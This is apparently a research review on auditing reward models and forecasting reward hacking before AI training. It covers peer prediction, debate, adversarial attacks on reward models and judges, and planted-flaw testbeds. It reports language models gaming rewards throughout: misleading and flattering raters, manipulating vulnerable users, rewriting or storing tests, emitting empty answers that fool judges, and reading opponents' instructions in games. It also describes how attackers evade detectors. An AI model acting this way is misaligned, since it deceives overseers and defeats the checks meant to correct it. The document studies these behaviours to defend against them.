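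These guarantees usually concern the average score. In *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, Zhang, Pennock and Xu (2025) point out that such guarantees assume a rater's satisfaction rises in proportion to the score. A contractor who gets a bonus only above a cut-off cares about the chance of reaching it, and a dishonest strategy with more variable scores might offer a better chance. Zhang and colleagues propose a stricter standard, under which honesty gives at least as good a chance as dishonesty of reaching any cut-off. They found that no existing mechanism meets this standard without strong assumptions, and designed one that does for yes-or-no judgments.

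Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, tried peer prediction with language models in place of raters. A small "expert" model estimates the probability of one model's answer before and after reading another model's answer, and the second model's score is the increase in log probability. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, then trained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert was about 60 times smaller than the model it scored. It also worked better than direct judging by a 7-billion-parameter model. Peer prediction took 20 to 80 GPU-hours on 37,000 questions, compared with 10 to 30 for direct judging.

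The set-up was favourable because only one of the four models supplying answers was instructed to deceive. The theorems cover a participant who deceives alone, not collusion. One theorem shows that honesty stays nearly optimal when participants start from different beliefs, but only if there are enough participants. If the relevant probabilities can differ by a factor of up to about 2.7, the theorem's formula requires about 1,470 participants and as many experts to keep the gain from lying on a four-option question below 0.1 with 95% confidence. The training experiment used four participants and one expert.

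*Users as Annotators* (2025) describes a more direct test of attention, in which users compare responses from two models and the developer already knows which model is better. Suppose a careful user picks the stronger model's response 80% of the time. If passing required 14 such picks in 20 comparisons, 91% of careful users would pass, but only 6% of users who click at random would. However, if the stronger model writes longer responses, a user who always picks the longer one would also pass.

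### Honest raters who are wrong

The main objection to all these analyses is that they check whether raters can gain by misreporting, but sincere raters can still be fooled or flattered. If most raters honestly prefer a confident wrong answer, the median rating will also favor it. VCG treats their preference as real value, and peer prediction rewards them for agreeing with one another.

Suppose raters accept 90% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones, and a policy is right half the time. Its approval rate is 65%. If it learns to write more persuasively and raters accept 65% of its wrong answers, its approval rate rises to 77.5%. To get the same extra reward without becoming more persuasive, it would have to correct half of its mistakes and be right 75% of the time, which may be much harder to learn.

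Wen and others observed this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They gave people 3 to 10 minutes to judge answers to reading questions and programming problems. Training on human feedback made the models better at convincing these people but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programs. The models are now obsolete, but better models would face the same incentive because it came from the raters' limited time and knowledge.

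In the same year, Williams and others trained models on feedback from simulated users, some of whom were easy to manipulate. Even when these were only 2% of users, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving normally with everyone else. A check of how reliable raters are on average would miss this.

Replacing people with AI judges does not solve the problem. Qiu and colleagues tested whether model judges' scores distinguished honest models' answers from deceptive models' answers. The judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the size difference was over 100 times, apparently because the expert only has to predict one answer from another, not decide which is more convincing. Peer prediction would not help with an error that all the participants share.

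To measure how easily raters are fooled, an auditor can plant wrong answers among the responses they judge and count how many they accept. The result depends on who writes the wrong answers, because the current policy's errors may be much less persuasive than the ones it learns to produce in training. Attacking the reward model trained from the ratings has the same problem, since the attacks may be weaker than the exploits the policy learns later. Flattery that raters liked has reached released products.

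### Debate

Debate is a feedback protocol meant to help honest judges who cannot check an answer themselves. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in 2018. Two models argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge, and training rewards the winner. An auditor can analyse this game before anyone trains a model to play it. The proposal's central claim is that honest play wins at equilibrium, because refuting a lie is easier than defending one.

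Suppose one debater claims that 1,024 receipts add up to £50,000, and the other knows that the total is £49,000. Each gives a subtotal for both halves of the list. They must disagree about at least one half, so they divide that half again. After ten rounds they disagree about a single receipt, which the judge can check, so the honest debater wins whatever the opponent does.

This works only if the honest debater can find the false step. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported an "obfuscated arguments problem" in trials where people debated physics questions. A dishonest debater could make a long argument that the honest debater knew had a false conclusion but could not find the error in. If one step in 100 is false, a judge who checks a random step has a 1% chance of finding it. The honest debater can only insist that some step must be wrong, and a dishonest debater could say the same about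 a sound argument.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate in 2025. One model, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each smaller claim a probability of being true, without having to find the error. The prover then picks an estimate it disputes and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. In the 100-step argument, the estimator can give every step a probability of 99%. If errors are independent, the chance that all the steps are true is then about 37%. If the prover also does not know where the error is, it has no good way to show that a particular estimate is wrong.

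They proved that an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent if the answer is stable, meaning that small errors in the estimates don't change it. The 100-step argument isn't stable, because raising each estimate from 99% to 99.9% raises the chance that every step is true from 37% to 90%.

Khan and others tested a simpler form of debate in 2024, using questions about stories the judges had not read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help, and model judges 76% of the time, compared with 48%. The debaters could support their arguments with verified quotations from the story, but many real tasks offer no such evidence.

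Debate also depends on the two models really competing. UK AISI lists defining how independent AI models must be for such protocols to work as an open problem. In 2025, Buhl and others sketched a safety case for debate. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, and theirs rests on four claims: that training makes the model good at debate, that a model good at debate is mostly honest, that it stays honest after release, and that its use can tolerate occasional errors. An auditor can examine the second claim before training because it concerns the rules of the game, but the first and third depend on the model that training produces.

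## Experiments that attack reward models before training

Even honest ratings leave flaws in a reward model, and the model can add errors of its own. An auditor can search for both by attacking the finished reward model before any real training run. The auditor freezes the model's weights and looks for bad answers that it scores highly. People only need to check what the search finds.

### What benchmark accuracy misses

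A reward model's accuracy at ranking pairs of test answers predicts its usefulness less well as training moves the policy away from answers like those in the test. *RewardBench 2* (2025), which introduces a benchmark of this kind, reports that its scores predict performance well when a developer uses the reward model to pick the best of several answers from a fixed model. For reinforcement learning, a high score is necessary but not sufficient for good performance.

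An average score can also hide a weakness to one trick. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight reward models on pairs of a good answer and a "hacked" one. On average they preferred the good answer 68 to 84% of the time, but in a category called hedge stripping one model did so only 21% of the time. A model with 20 billion parameters did worse than several smaller ones in most categories. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found in *One Bias After Another* that five strong reward models still had biases involving length, flattery and overconfidence, despite earlier work on all three, as well as a bias towards the styles of particular language models. Fixed tests like these cover only the tricks that people have already thought of.

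In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct evidence that reward models with similar accuracy can differ in how exploitable they are. They trained one reward model in the usual way and a second that also learned from bad answers found by an attack. The two scored almost the same on the original RewardBench (83.3 and 84.0), but policies trained on the second kept improving on the starting model for two to three times as many steps as policies trained on the first.

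### Training a policy to attack

The attack that produced those bad answers, called Adv-RM, uses reinforcement learning. The attacker starts as an ordinary language model, Llama 3.1 8B, and trains to write answers that the target reward model scores highly and another reward model scores very low. As long as the target scores an answer above the average for ordinary answers, the attacker's reward is

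target's score − λ × other model's score

Bukharin and colleagues tried values of λ from 8 to 12. Suppose the target model scores an excellent answer 5 and a bad one 1, while the other model scores them 1 and −2. With λ at 1, the attacker would get a reward of 4 for the excellent answer and 3 for the bad one, so it would learn to write excellent answers that the two models merely disagree about. With λ at 10, it would get −5 for the excellent answer and 21 for the bad one.

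An attack succeeds if the target reward model ranks the attacker's answer above an ordinary one but a judge prefers the ordinary one. Bukharin and colleagues attacked three leading reward models and used three kinds of judge.

| Reward model attacked | Success, human judges | Success, DeepSeek-R1 | Success, Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Gemma 27B | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | 83% | 71% | 24% |
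| Nemotron 340B | 79% | 76% | 82% |

The attacks exposed a different flaw in each model. Skywork-Gemma gave high scores to answers that only repeated the prompt, Llama-Nemotron to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and Nemotron 340B to answers without punctuation. Attacks on one model worked poorly or not at all on the others, so an auditor has to attack each reward model separately. An attacker model with 8 billion parameters defeated a reward model with 340 billion, so the attacker does not need to be large.

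For comparison, the team trained an ordinary policy on each reward for three times as many steps as gave the best results. Based on the human judges' verdicts, only 18 to 24% of its answers were successful attacks. A dedicated attacker therefore finds flaws much faster than ordinary training does, but the attacker's success rate is a poor estimate of how often an ordinary policy will exploit them.

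The attack also required a lot of compute, about 192 GPU-hours, which is as much as training the policy. Two rounds of attack and repair tripled the total compute for training the reward model and policy, from 224 to 672 GPU-hours.

### Who decides that an answer is bad

When two reward models disagree about an answer, at least one must be wrong, but the disagreement does not show which. Bukharin and colleagues measured how much this matters in an artificial setting where a third reward model stood in for human values. The full attack succeeded 93% of the time under a strict definition of success. When they weighted the two reward models equally, which rewarded the attacker for disagreement alone, success fell to 16%. An auditor who counted those disagreements as exploits would have been wrong about most of them.

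The measured success rate also depends on the judge. Four people who did not know which method had produced each answer judged 83% of the attacks on Llama-Nemotron 70B successful, while Llama 405B judged 24% successful. An auditor who relied on Llama 405B would have considered this reward model by far the safest of the three. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that AI judges may wrongly favor the same answers as the reward model. Part of the gap may also come from the scoring rule, which counted an AI judge's preference only if it stayed the same when the answers swapped places.

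The audit misses any error that the other reward model shares with the target, because the attacker gets no reward for finding it. Human judges can't catch these errors either, because they see only the answers the attacker produces.

### The Hacker and the Auditor

In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) replace the other reward model with a detector that learns during the attack. The attacker, called the Hacker, is a language model trained against a frozen reward model. The detector, called the Auditor, is a small network with 25 to 50 million weights. It estimates the probability that an answer is genuinely good from the numbers the reward model computes just before its final score, without reading the answer itself.

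The Hacker earns the reward model's score plus 0.5 times the natural logarithm of the Auditor's probability. It loses 0.05 when that probability is 0.9 and 1.15 when it is 0.1. A further penalty keeps its answers close to ordinary language. The Hacker therefore learns to write answers that score highly and get past the Auditor.

The Auditor learns from examples of good and bad answers. The good ones are answers that people preferred in the reward model's original data, which Beigi and colleagues also checked against a separate measure for each task. To pick the bad ones, they give each of the Hacker's answers a suspicion score:

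suspicion = (1 − C) × G

G measures how far the Hacker's answer outscores the one people preferred, relative to the gap between the preferred and rejected answers. If the rejected answer scores 1, the preferred one 2 and the Hacker's 4, G is 2. C compares directions inside the reward model. It is 1 if the Hacker's answer differs from the rejected answer in the same way as the preferred one does, and 0 if the two differences are unrelated. An answer looks suspicious when it earns an unusually high score for reasons unlike those behind people's preferences. With a G of 2, suspicion is 0.2 when C is 0.9 and 1.6 when C is 0.2.

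Training alternates between the two models. For the first 200 steps, the Auditor updates once for every five updates of the Hacker. After that, it updates only when the Hacker is evading detection. The Auditor also trains on up to 1,000 earlier exploits it missed, so that it does not forget them while learning new ones.

This first stage can serve as an audit before training. Beigi and colleagues ran it on three known weaknesses: flattery, where a model gives up a correct answer because the user disagrees; excessive length; and code gaming, where a model stores test answers or changes the tests. A Hacker trained on all three raised flattery from 36% to 69%, length exploits from 8% to 78%, and code gaming from 4% to 60%. Ordinary reinforcement learning without a defence reached 72% for flattery and 61% for code gaming, so the Hacker closely estimated how bad these two problems would become.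 But the team chose the three weaknesses in advance and had a measure for each, so the match doesn't show that the Hacker would reveal an exploit nobody was measuring. Still, a Hacker trained only on code gaming also raised flattery, to 59%.

The suspicion score comes from inside the reward model under attack, so it is not an independent check. To test it, Beigi and colleagues trained another Auditor on exploits identified with the separate task measures. That Auditor's detection score was 0.80, compared with 0.82 for the usual Auditor, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The suspicion score therefore seems to work about as well as outside labels on these tasks. For code gaming, however, the outside labels came from GPT-4, which can also make mistakes.

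In another test, the team collected 500 good answers and 500 exploits, all with high rewards. The reward model scored the two groups almost equally, averaging 0.91 for the good answers and 0.89 for the exploits. GPT-4, which read only the text, averaged 0.78 and 0.34, while the Auditor averaged 0.89 and 0.21. The Auditor had an advantage in this comparison because the good answers came from the same pool as its training examples. It may also have learned partly to recognise the Hacker's style rather than exploitation itself.

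The method can't detect flaws in the preferences themselves, a limit Beigi and colleagues acknowledge. If raters preferred flattering answers, the reward model's direction for "better" includes flattery, and C treats a flattering answer as genuine. The method also requires access to the reward model's internal numbers, which a developer has for its own model but an outside auditor may not.

### Filtering rewards during training

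The second stage is a defence during training rather than an audit. A new policy trains on the reward model's score multiplied by the square or cube of the Auditor's probability. With the square, an answer that the Auditor rates at 0.89 keeps 79% of its reward, while one rated at 0.21 keeps 4%.

Beigi and colleagues also retrained the reward model on the Hacker's answers and then ran ordinary reinforcement learning with no filter, to separate the audit's value from the filter's. The results below are for Llama 3.1 8B.

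| Measure | Before reinforcement learning | No defence | Reward model retrained | Auditor filters rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | 34.1% | 67.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Helpfulness score | 44.8 | 79.2 | 70.4 | 78.6 |
| Answer length in tokens | 142 | 341 | 184 | 157 |
| Code gaming | 3.8% | 56.9% | 32.3% | 18.4% |
| Problems solved on hidden tests | 31.6% | 37.1% | 36.8% | 38.4% |

Retraining removed most of the extra flattery and length but less than half of the extra code gaming, and it made the policy less helpful. The filter did better on every measure. Llama 2 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B gave similar results. All three models are small by current standards, and a stronger policy might learn to evade an Auditor that stays frozen during training. Beigi and colleagues expect the Auditor to remain effective because it has already trained against a Hacker that tried to evade it.

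An Auditor's performance also depends on which exploits it was trained on. Auditors trained on flattery detected length exploits fairly well, and vice versa, with scores of 0.75 to 0.77. Scores fell to between 0.55 and 0.62, not much better than guessing, when Auditors were trained on code gaming and tested on another exploit, or the reverse.

### Searching without a trained attacker

In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) build each attack one token at a time. They start with a language model trained on reversed preferences, so that it tends to write bad answers. At each step, they take the model's most likely next tokens and choose one that the reward model scores highly and that still reads fluently. They also run this search in reverse, starting with a model that writes good answers and looking for ones that the reward model underrates.

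Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 judged whether the supposedly good and bad answers really were good and bad. The search was better at finding underrated good answers than random edits or a language model asked to vary listed features, but only about as effective as those simpler methods at finding overrated bad ones. That is a drawback for an incentive audit, since overrated bad answers are the ones a policy can exploit.

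An even simpler approach changes existing answers or prompts in ways that should not affect which answer is better. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 reward models with ten kinds of change, such as typing errors, synonyms, longer answers and translation. It measured each model's confidence in the better answer, calculated from the gap between the two answers' scores. If the gap shrinks from 2 to 1, confidence falls from 0.88 to 0.73, but accuracy stays the same because the better answer still scores higher.

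To check that a drop is not due to chance, Zang and colleagues compare each pair before and after the change, then randomly reverse the signs of these differences many times. The drop is statistically significant if few of the random versions have an average drop as large. They also correct for running many tests at once. They write that 21 of the 26 models failed both when prompts changed and when answers changed. In their published results for chat questions, 15 models appear to have significant drops under both kinds of change, and 22 under at least one. By either count, most of the models were fragile, especially when the answers changed language or wording.

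A loss of confidence is not an exploit, because the bad answer may still score lower than the good one. Nobody judges individual answers in this test, which instead assumes that the benchmark's original verdict still holds after the change. A poor translation could make that assumption false.

Zang and colleagues also tested whether a reward model's fragility predicts problems in training. They used each of ten reward models to train one policy on clean data and another on data with such changes, then had GPT-5 compare the two policies' answers. The more fragile the reward model, the worse the second policy did, with a rank correlation of −0.88. But they had deliberately picked five robust and five fragile reward models, which tends to make a correlation look stronger. Also, the experiment measured how much noisy data harms a policy, not whether the policy learns to hack.

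Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, use changes of this kind to detect exploitation itself. They reformat an answer without changing its content, then change the content without changing the format, and compare how much each change affects the score. In one legitimate answer, format accounted for 0.08 of the score and content for 0.15, giving format a share of about a third. A share above a chosen threshold suggests that the policy is earning reward through headings and bullet points.

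Groups of three people provided the independent verdict on 1,200 answers. The full detector combines this test with two others. With GPT-4 as the scorer, it found 79% of the cases that people had identified as gaming, and 74% of its alarms were correct. When an attacker knew how the detector worked and tried to evade it, the share of correct alarms fell to 66%. Akter and colleagues designed the detector to monitor a policy during training, so it normally warns after training has begun. An auditor could still apply the format test to answers from a trained attacker.

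### Attacks on models that score reasoning steps

Some reward models score each step of a solution instead of the whole answer. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested such models on mathematics with three increasingly strong attacks. The final check used problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, which have known answers, so it did not depend on anyone's opinion.

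The weakest attack edited existing solutions. Rewording them barely changed the scores, which is correct behavior for a reward model. But removing the question lowered the score from Qwen's 7-billion-parameter model by only 0.07 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Inserting false assumptions lowered the score from a Skywork model of the same size by only 0.15.

A stronger attack used the reward model's gradients to find 100 tokens that raised the scores of flawed solutions. Against a small Skywork model, these tokens raised the average score on unseen problems from 0.31 to 0.92. They had little effect on the larger Skywork model. The Qwen model's score fell slightly, so an auditor who stopped testing at this point would have approved it.

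The strongest attack trained a small policy on the reward. With the Qwen reward model, the policy reached a perfect score within 100 training steps while its accuracy fell to zero. It had learned to write one sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step, and then stop. This worked because the Qwen model scores a solution by its worst step, and the sentence contains no error. The token search could not have found this exploit, which omits the solution, because it only added text to existing solutions.

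With the small Skywork model, reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8 while accuracy never exceeded 4%. To find out what the policy had learned, Tiwari and colleagues reworded its solutions to unseen problems without changing the mathematics. Training had raised the solutions' average score from 0.25 to 0.64, and rewording lowered it to 0.47, so 43% of the gain came from style. The policy had only 1.5 billion parameters and was probably too weak to solve many of these problems, so it had few other ways to earn reward. The experiment shows that the exploits exist and that ordinary training can find them, but a stronger policy might have used them less.

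### Whether repairs stop new attackers

Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 of the attacker's answers to the reward model's training data, labelled as worse than ordinary answers, and attacked again. After two rounds, their attack no longer worked. Adding more than about 1,000 examples made the policies trained with the reward model worse, perhaps because the examples were too alike. A failed attack, like a search for regret, gives only a lower bound on what a better attack could achieve. Reusing the attack that guided the repair is an especially weak test.

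Beigi and colleagues provide a more independent test of Adv-RM, because they trained ordinary policies on reward models repaired with it. For Llama 3.1 8B, the repair removed about 60% of the increase in flattery from training, but only 39% of the increase in code gaming. Their own method, retraining on the Hacker's answers, removed 73% and 46%. They think Adv-RM did worse because its two reward models learned from the same data and share many errors. They were testing a rival to their own method, but the result is consistent with the blind spot that Bukharin and colleagues describe.

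Repairs based on other searches also partly transferred to new tests. Pathmanathan and Huang added 4,253 corrected pairs to a set of 42,537, then tested the reward model on added length, repetition, misspellings and capital letters, none of which had guided their search. Robustness improved by 35 to 45% on average, though it got slightly worse for capital letters. Accuracy on unchanged pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7%. *RewardExplainer* (2026) examined 50 pairs of answers, identified six likely flaws in a reward model and used such flaws to retrain three reward models. All three improved on two separate benchmarks of exploits and biases. In both studies the new tests were fixed in advance, so no attacker could adapt to the repaired model.

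*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested AI judges that compare an answer with a reference solution, and found that GPT-4o accepted a lone colon as correct up to 35% of the time. The paper also trained new judges that rejected almost all of ten such empty answers. *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) replaced this fixed list with an automatic search that builds short phrases from the tokens the judge predicts are likely to come next. Across 24 combinations of judge and dataset, the fixed list fooled judges 54 to 72% of the time, while the new phrases fooled them more than 90% of the time in 22 of the combinations. The phrases contain no solution, so an auditor doesn't need another judge to decide that they are wrong. A repaired judge that rejects all ten known phrases may still accept others that a search like this would find.

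## Experiments that forecast which flaws a model will learn to exploit

An automatic search can find more flaws in a grader than a developer has time to repair, and a policy may never exploit most of them. It would help to know which ones the policy will find first during training, and how soon. Researchers usually study this by planting a known flaw in a grader or an environment, letting a model work there, and recording when it uses the flaw. A program can usually detect the use of a planted flaw, whereas with a natural flaw somebody has to decide whether each high-scoring answer was a cheat. But planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones.

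### Exposure

Training can reinforce an exploit only if the policy tries it and the grader rewards it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, multiply the two rates. If a training step has N responses, the policy uses an exploit in a share p of them, and the grader accepts it a share f of the time, then

exposure = N × p × f

is the average number of times per step that the exploit earns a reward. Suppose a step has 256 responses. An exploit that the policy uses 1% of the time and the grader accepts 90% of the time has an exposure of 2.3. One that the policy uses 2% of the time and the grader accepts 60% of the time has an exposure of 3.1, so it should take hold first even though the grader is better at rejecting it.

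Lyu and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on mathematics problems while AI judges compared its answers with reference solutions. The judges' flaws occurred naturally. Before training, the team measured how often seven judges accepted 14 kinds of empty answer, such as a lone brace or the words "Thought process:". The model wrote such answers in only 19 of 174,760 responses, too rarely for training to reinforce them, so the team fine-tuned it to write them more often, using data in which each kind made up 0.3, 1.2 or 4% of the examples.

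The policy learned an exploit in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in each of those 12, the first exploit it learned was the one with the highest exposure. The judge's acceptance rate alone would have picked the right exploit in six of the 12 runs, and the policy's own rate alone in two. Doubling the exposure roughly halved the time before the policy learned the exploit. The judges' ordinary accuracy predicted exploitation poorly. One judge was more accurate than the model it was built from (97.9% against 93.3%), but it accepted a lone brace on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original model. On hard problems, the policy exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the original model in one.

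Lyu and colleagues also recorded predictions before ten further runs. In six, they planted only two habits, chosen so that exposure disagreed with one of the two simpler measures, and exposure predicted correctly in all six. In the other four, they blocked one exploit with a rule, as a developer might after an audit, and correctly predicted the first exploit in three of the four runs.

No exploit took hold on problems that the policy could usually solve. GRPO compares attempts at the same problem, so an exploit that earns the only reward in a group of eight scores about 2.5 standard deviations above the group's average. If six of the eight attempts earn a reward, each scores only about 0.5 standard deviations above average, so training reinforces an exploit among them much less.

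The forecast covers only the first exploit. In three of the six two-habit runs, the second exploit overtook the first by step 300, although its exposure before training had been low. Once most responses use the first exploit, a different one has an advantage only if the judge accepts it more often. A developer who fixes only the predicted exploit may therefore delay exploitation only briefly.

Rare exploits are also hard to measure. The team estimated the policy's habits from 4,000 responses, about 5% of the number in a training run. A sample of that size has a 67% chance of missing an exploit that the policy uses once in 10,000 responses. Such an exploit would appear about eight times in a run of this length. That is probably harmless, since the successful exploits in the main runs had each been rewarded at least 234 times before they took hold. In a run 100 times as long, it would appear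 about 770 times even if training never made it more common.

### Discoverability and exploitability

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted a flaw in the reward rather than a habit in the policy. In their test environment, CHERRL, one AI judge scores a response against a list of criteria. A second judge adds 0.5 if the response has an irrelevant feature: particular words, a friendly closing phrase, self-praise or a rigid three-part format. Because the two scores stay separate, the team can see when the bonus starts to drive the reward.

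They trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on two kinds of task, following instructions and answering health questions. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight settings. They call a bias more discoverable the sooner hacking begins, and more exploitable the faster it spreads afterwards.

To explain discoverability, they used an odds ratio to measure the association between the feature and good responses in the first 60 steps, before any hacking. If 20% of good responses and 32% of poor ones contain self-praise, the odds of self-praise are 0.25 and 0.47, and the odds ratio is 0.53. A ratio above 1 would mean the feature was more common in good responses.

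| Task | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | Three-part format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Health | Friendly closing | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |

Within each kind of task, hacking began sooner when the ratio was higher. This is likely because training on good work also reinforces whatever features come with it. An auditor could estimate the ratio from the starting policy's responses, without training the model.

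The evidence is weaker than Wang and colleagues suggest. When they changed the bonus to 0.3 or 1, they retested only two settings. Their published figures show that at both bonus sizes, hacking appeared earlier in the health setting, which had the lower odds ratio. This contradicts their statement that higher odds ratios still went with earlier hacking, though comparing settings with different tasks may be unfair. The odds ratio also ignores how common a feature is, which affects how often the model is exposed to it. Wang and colleagues suspect that rarity explains why no hacking appeared in two settings, a friendly closing on instruction tasks and the three-part format on health questions.

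Exploitability seemed to depend on how easily the model could produce the feature. In five of the six settings, use of the feature rose by at least 40 percentage points in the 100 steps after hacking began. The exception was the three-part format. When asked directly for each feature, the untrained model produced the other three 95 to 100% of the time but the format only 66% of the time. A larger reward does not help much if the policy has trouble carrying out the exploit. Raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1 made hacking start at step 262 instead of step 316, but the format still took about 140 steps to go from 20 to 30% of responses.

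### The training plan

Exposure ranks the exploits available to one policy on one set of tasks, but it is less useful for predicting how two training plans will differ. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) found that a policy that hacked more before training sometimes took much longer to reach the point of hacking most of the time than one that hacked less. Even with the same starting policy, the order of the tasks, the learning rate and the number of attempts per task all changed the timing.

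The main environment has nearly 1,000 programming problems and one known loophole. The prompt names run_tests() as the function that will check the solution but omits its code, so the policy can write its own version that passes anything. SimHack is a small simulator of training in this environment. For each problem, it tracks the probabilities of a correct answer, a hack and anything else. It draws simulated attempts from these probabilities, then uses patterns learned from real runs to update them for both the attempted problem and others.

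Deng and colleagues fitted the SimHack simulator to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters. They then used it to predict when half of all responses would be hacks under eight training plans for a model with 4 billion parameters. SimHack's average error in the median step was 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for an estimate from five real runs of each plan. One plan had zero error in both figures, probably because its runs never reached 50% hacks and the scoring then used the final step. Without that plan, SimHack's average error is 12.9%.

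The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours, while one run of the larger model takes about 49, so the method seems to use less compute once a developer wants to compare more than two plans. That comparison excludes the compute needed to measure the larger model's starting behaviour. For that, the team sampled 1,024 responses per problem, about a million in total, or roughly 20 times as many as a typical run generates.

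Putting easy problems first, a common practice, made hacking take hold earlier, perhaps because it left the hard problems together at the end, with few honest successes to compete with the exploit. Allowing more attempts per problem had the same effect. Deng and colleagues used the simulator to choose four other orderings, and real runs with these took almost twice as long on average to reach the halfway mark as runs with four ordinary orderings. However, the simulator learns from runs in which the exploit has already appeared and a detector can recognise it, so it can predict when a known exploit will take over but not what else a policy might find.

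### Ability and inclination

EleutherAI's djinn, a testbed of coding problems, covers a wider range of exploits. Each exploit type has a verifier with only that weakness, and a secure verifier checks the same submission. A submission that passes the weak verifier and fails the secure one counts as a hack. Some exploits are trivial, such as adding a particular comment to the code, while others require the program to inspect the verifier's memory as it runs. Each problem includes a hint, disguised as a log or a specification, that lets a model work out the exploit.

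When reinforcement learning on djinn produced little hacking, EleutherAI fine-tuned models on examples of 13 exploit types and tested them on the other 13. When asked to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B both found about 35% of them. Without that request, GPT-OSS still hacked in about 25% of cases, but Qwen did so in fewer than 5%. An audit that measured only the models' ability to find exploits would have rated them equally risky. Hack detection was also imperfect, because many of the apparent hacks in the earlier reinforcement learning runs were genuine but buggy attempts at a solution that passed a weak test.

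In a later study, EleutherAI tried to forecast which exploits GPT-OSS 20B would learn during training while they were still too rare to measure directly. It used importance sampling, which makes a rare event more common and then corrects the estimate for that change. The team started the model's reasoning with a few words that led towards an exploit and measured how often an exploit followed. It then scaled the result down by how much less likely the model was to write those words than the source that supplied them. If an opening leads to an exploit half the time, but the model is a million times less likely to write it than the source, the opening adds one in two million to the estimate.

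The team fine-tuned a copy of the model on exploits without any reasoning, let the copy reason freely, and used its first words as natural-sounding openings. Early estimates were still far too low. At the first checkpoint, the measured exploit rate was about 3 in 10,000, or 100,000 times the estimated rate of 3 in a billion. Later estimates were too high, and some exceeded 100%.

The early underestimates seem to have occurred because the borrowed openings were about cheating, while the first exploits looked accidental. Of 56 early exploits at one checkpoint, 62.5% came with no reasoning that mentioned cheating, bypassing or anything similar. By a later checkpoint, when exploits were common, that share had fallen to 16.7%.

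The trend in the estimates was much more useful than their size. EleutherAI used the rise over the first two or three checkpoints to predict whether each exploit type would later exceed 10% of responses. The predictions scored 0.90 with two checkpoints and 1.00 with three, where 0.5 is guessing. When a different model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote the openings, the predictions scored only 0.27 and 0.52.

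EleutherAI warns that this test was unrealistically easy. The model learned by fine-tuning on exploits, not by reinforcement learning, and eight of the ten negative cases came from models trained on other data. The method therefore mostly had to distinguish a model that was learning to cheat from models that were not. It also needs checkpoints from training that has already started. So does a score in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), which comes from probing the policy directly about known hacks and rises about 40 steps before the hacking rate. Both are better suited to stopping a run early than to approving one in advance.

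### A rehearsal run

All these forecasts start from a list of exploits. One proposal for extending the list is a rehearsal run. The developer trains the model with a prompt that tells it to look for unintended exploits, use any it finds, and label each one with the word "CHEAT" and an explanation. The developer searches the responses for that word, checks which exploits are real, fixes the flaws that allow them, and continues until no new exploits appear. The real run then starts from the original model with an ordinary prompt. A version that uses less compute skips the training and only samples responses with the special prompt.

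There is little direct evidence for the method, which worked in one environment with little testing. EleutherAI's experience gives it some indirect support, since its Qwen models learned to hack very slowly unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. A short run with such a prompt can therefore reveal exploits that ordinary training might take much longer to find.

The labels are the weak point because a model can label only what it recognises as cheating, and the early exploits in EleutherAI's study mostly came from innocent reasoning. A chatbot might also learn to flatter users without reasoning about it, and a habit it had before the rehearsal would not stand out as a new exploit. The rehearsal also doesn't show which exploit a model would find first in an ordinary run, because the prompt changes how often the model tries each one. A developer could find that order by measuring the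 exposure of the rehearsal's exploits under the ordinary prompt.

### Planted flaws for larger models

Most researchers can't afford to train a large model repeatedly, but they can test how often a trained model uses a planted flaw. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) added a small file system to 21 text games such as Wordle and Battleship. Some games had a file containing the solution, and some had a bug in their visible source code. In two-player games, the model could read its opponent's instructions or insert text into them. A program recorded every use of these flaws.

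Each trial consisted of three games in a row, and across 12 models an average of 17.2% of trials included a hack. The rate was 34.8% for exploiting bugs, 17.5% for reading the opponent's instructions, 12.7% for opening solution files and 3.8% for inserting text. A model's rate on one flaw poorly predicted its rate on another. For example, GPT-5.4 mini never opened a solution file but exploited bugs in 40% of trials. Models generally hacked more when the game was harder and less when the solution was better hidden.

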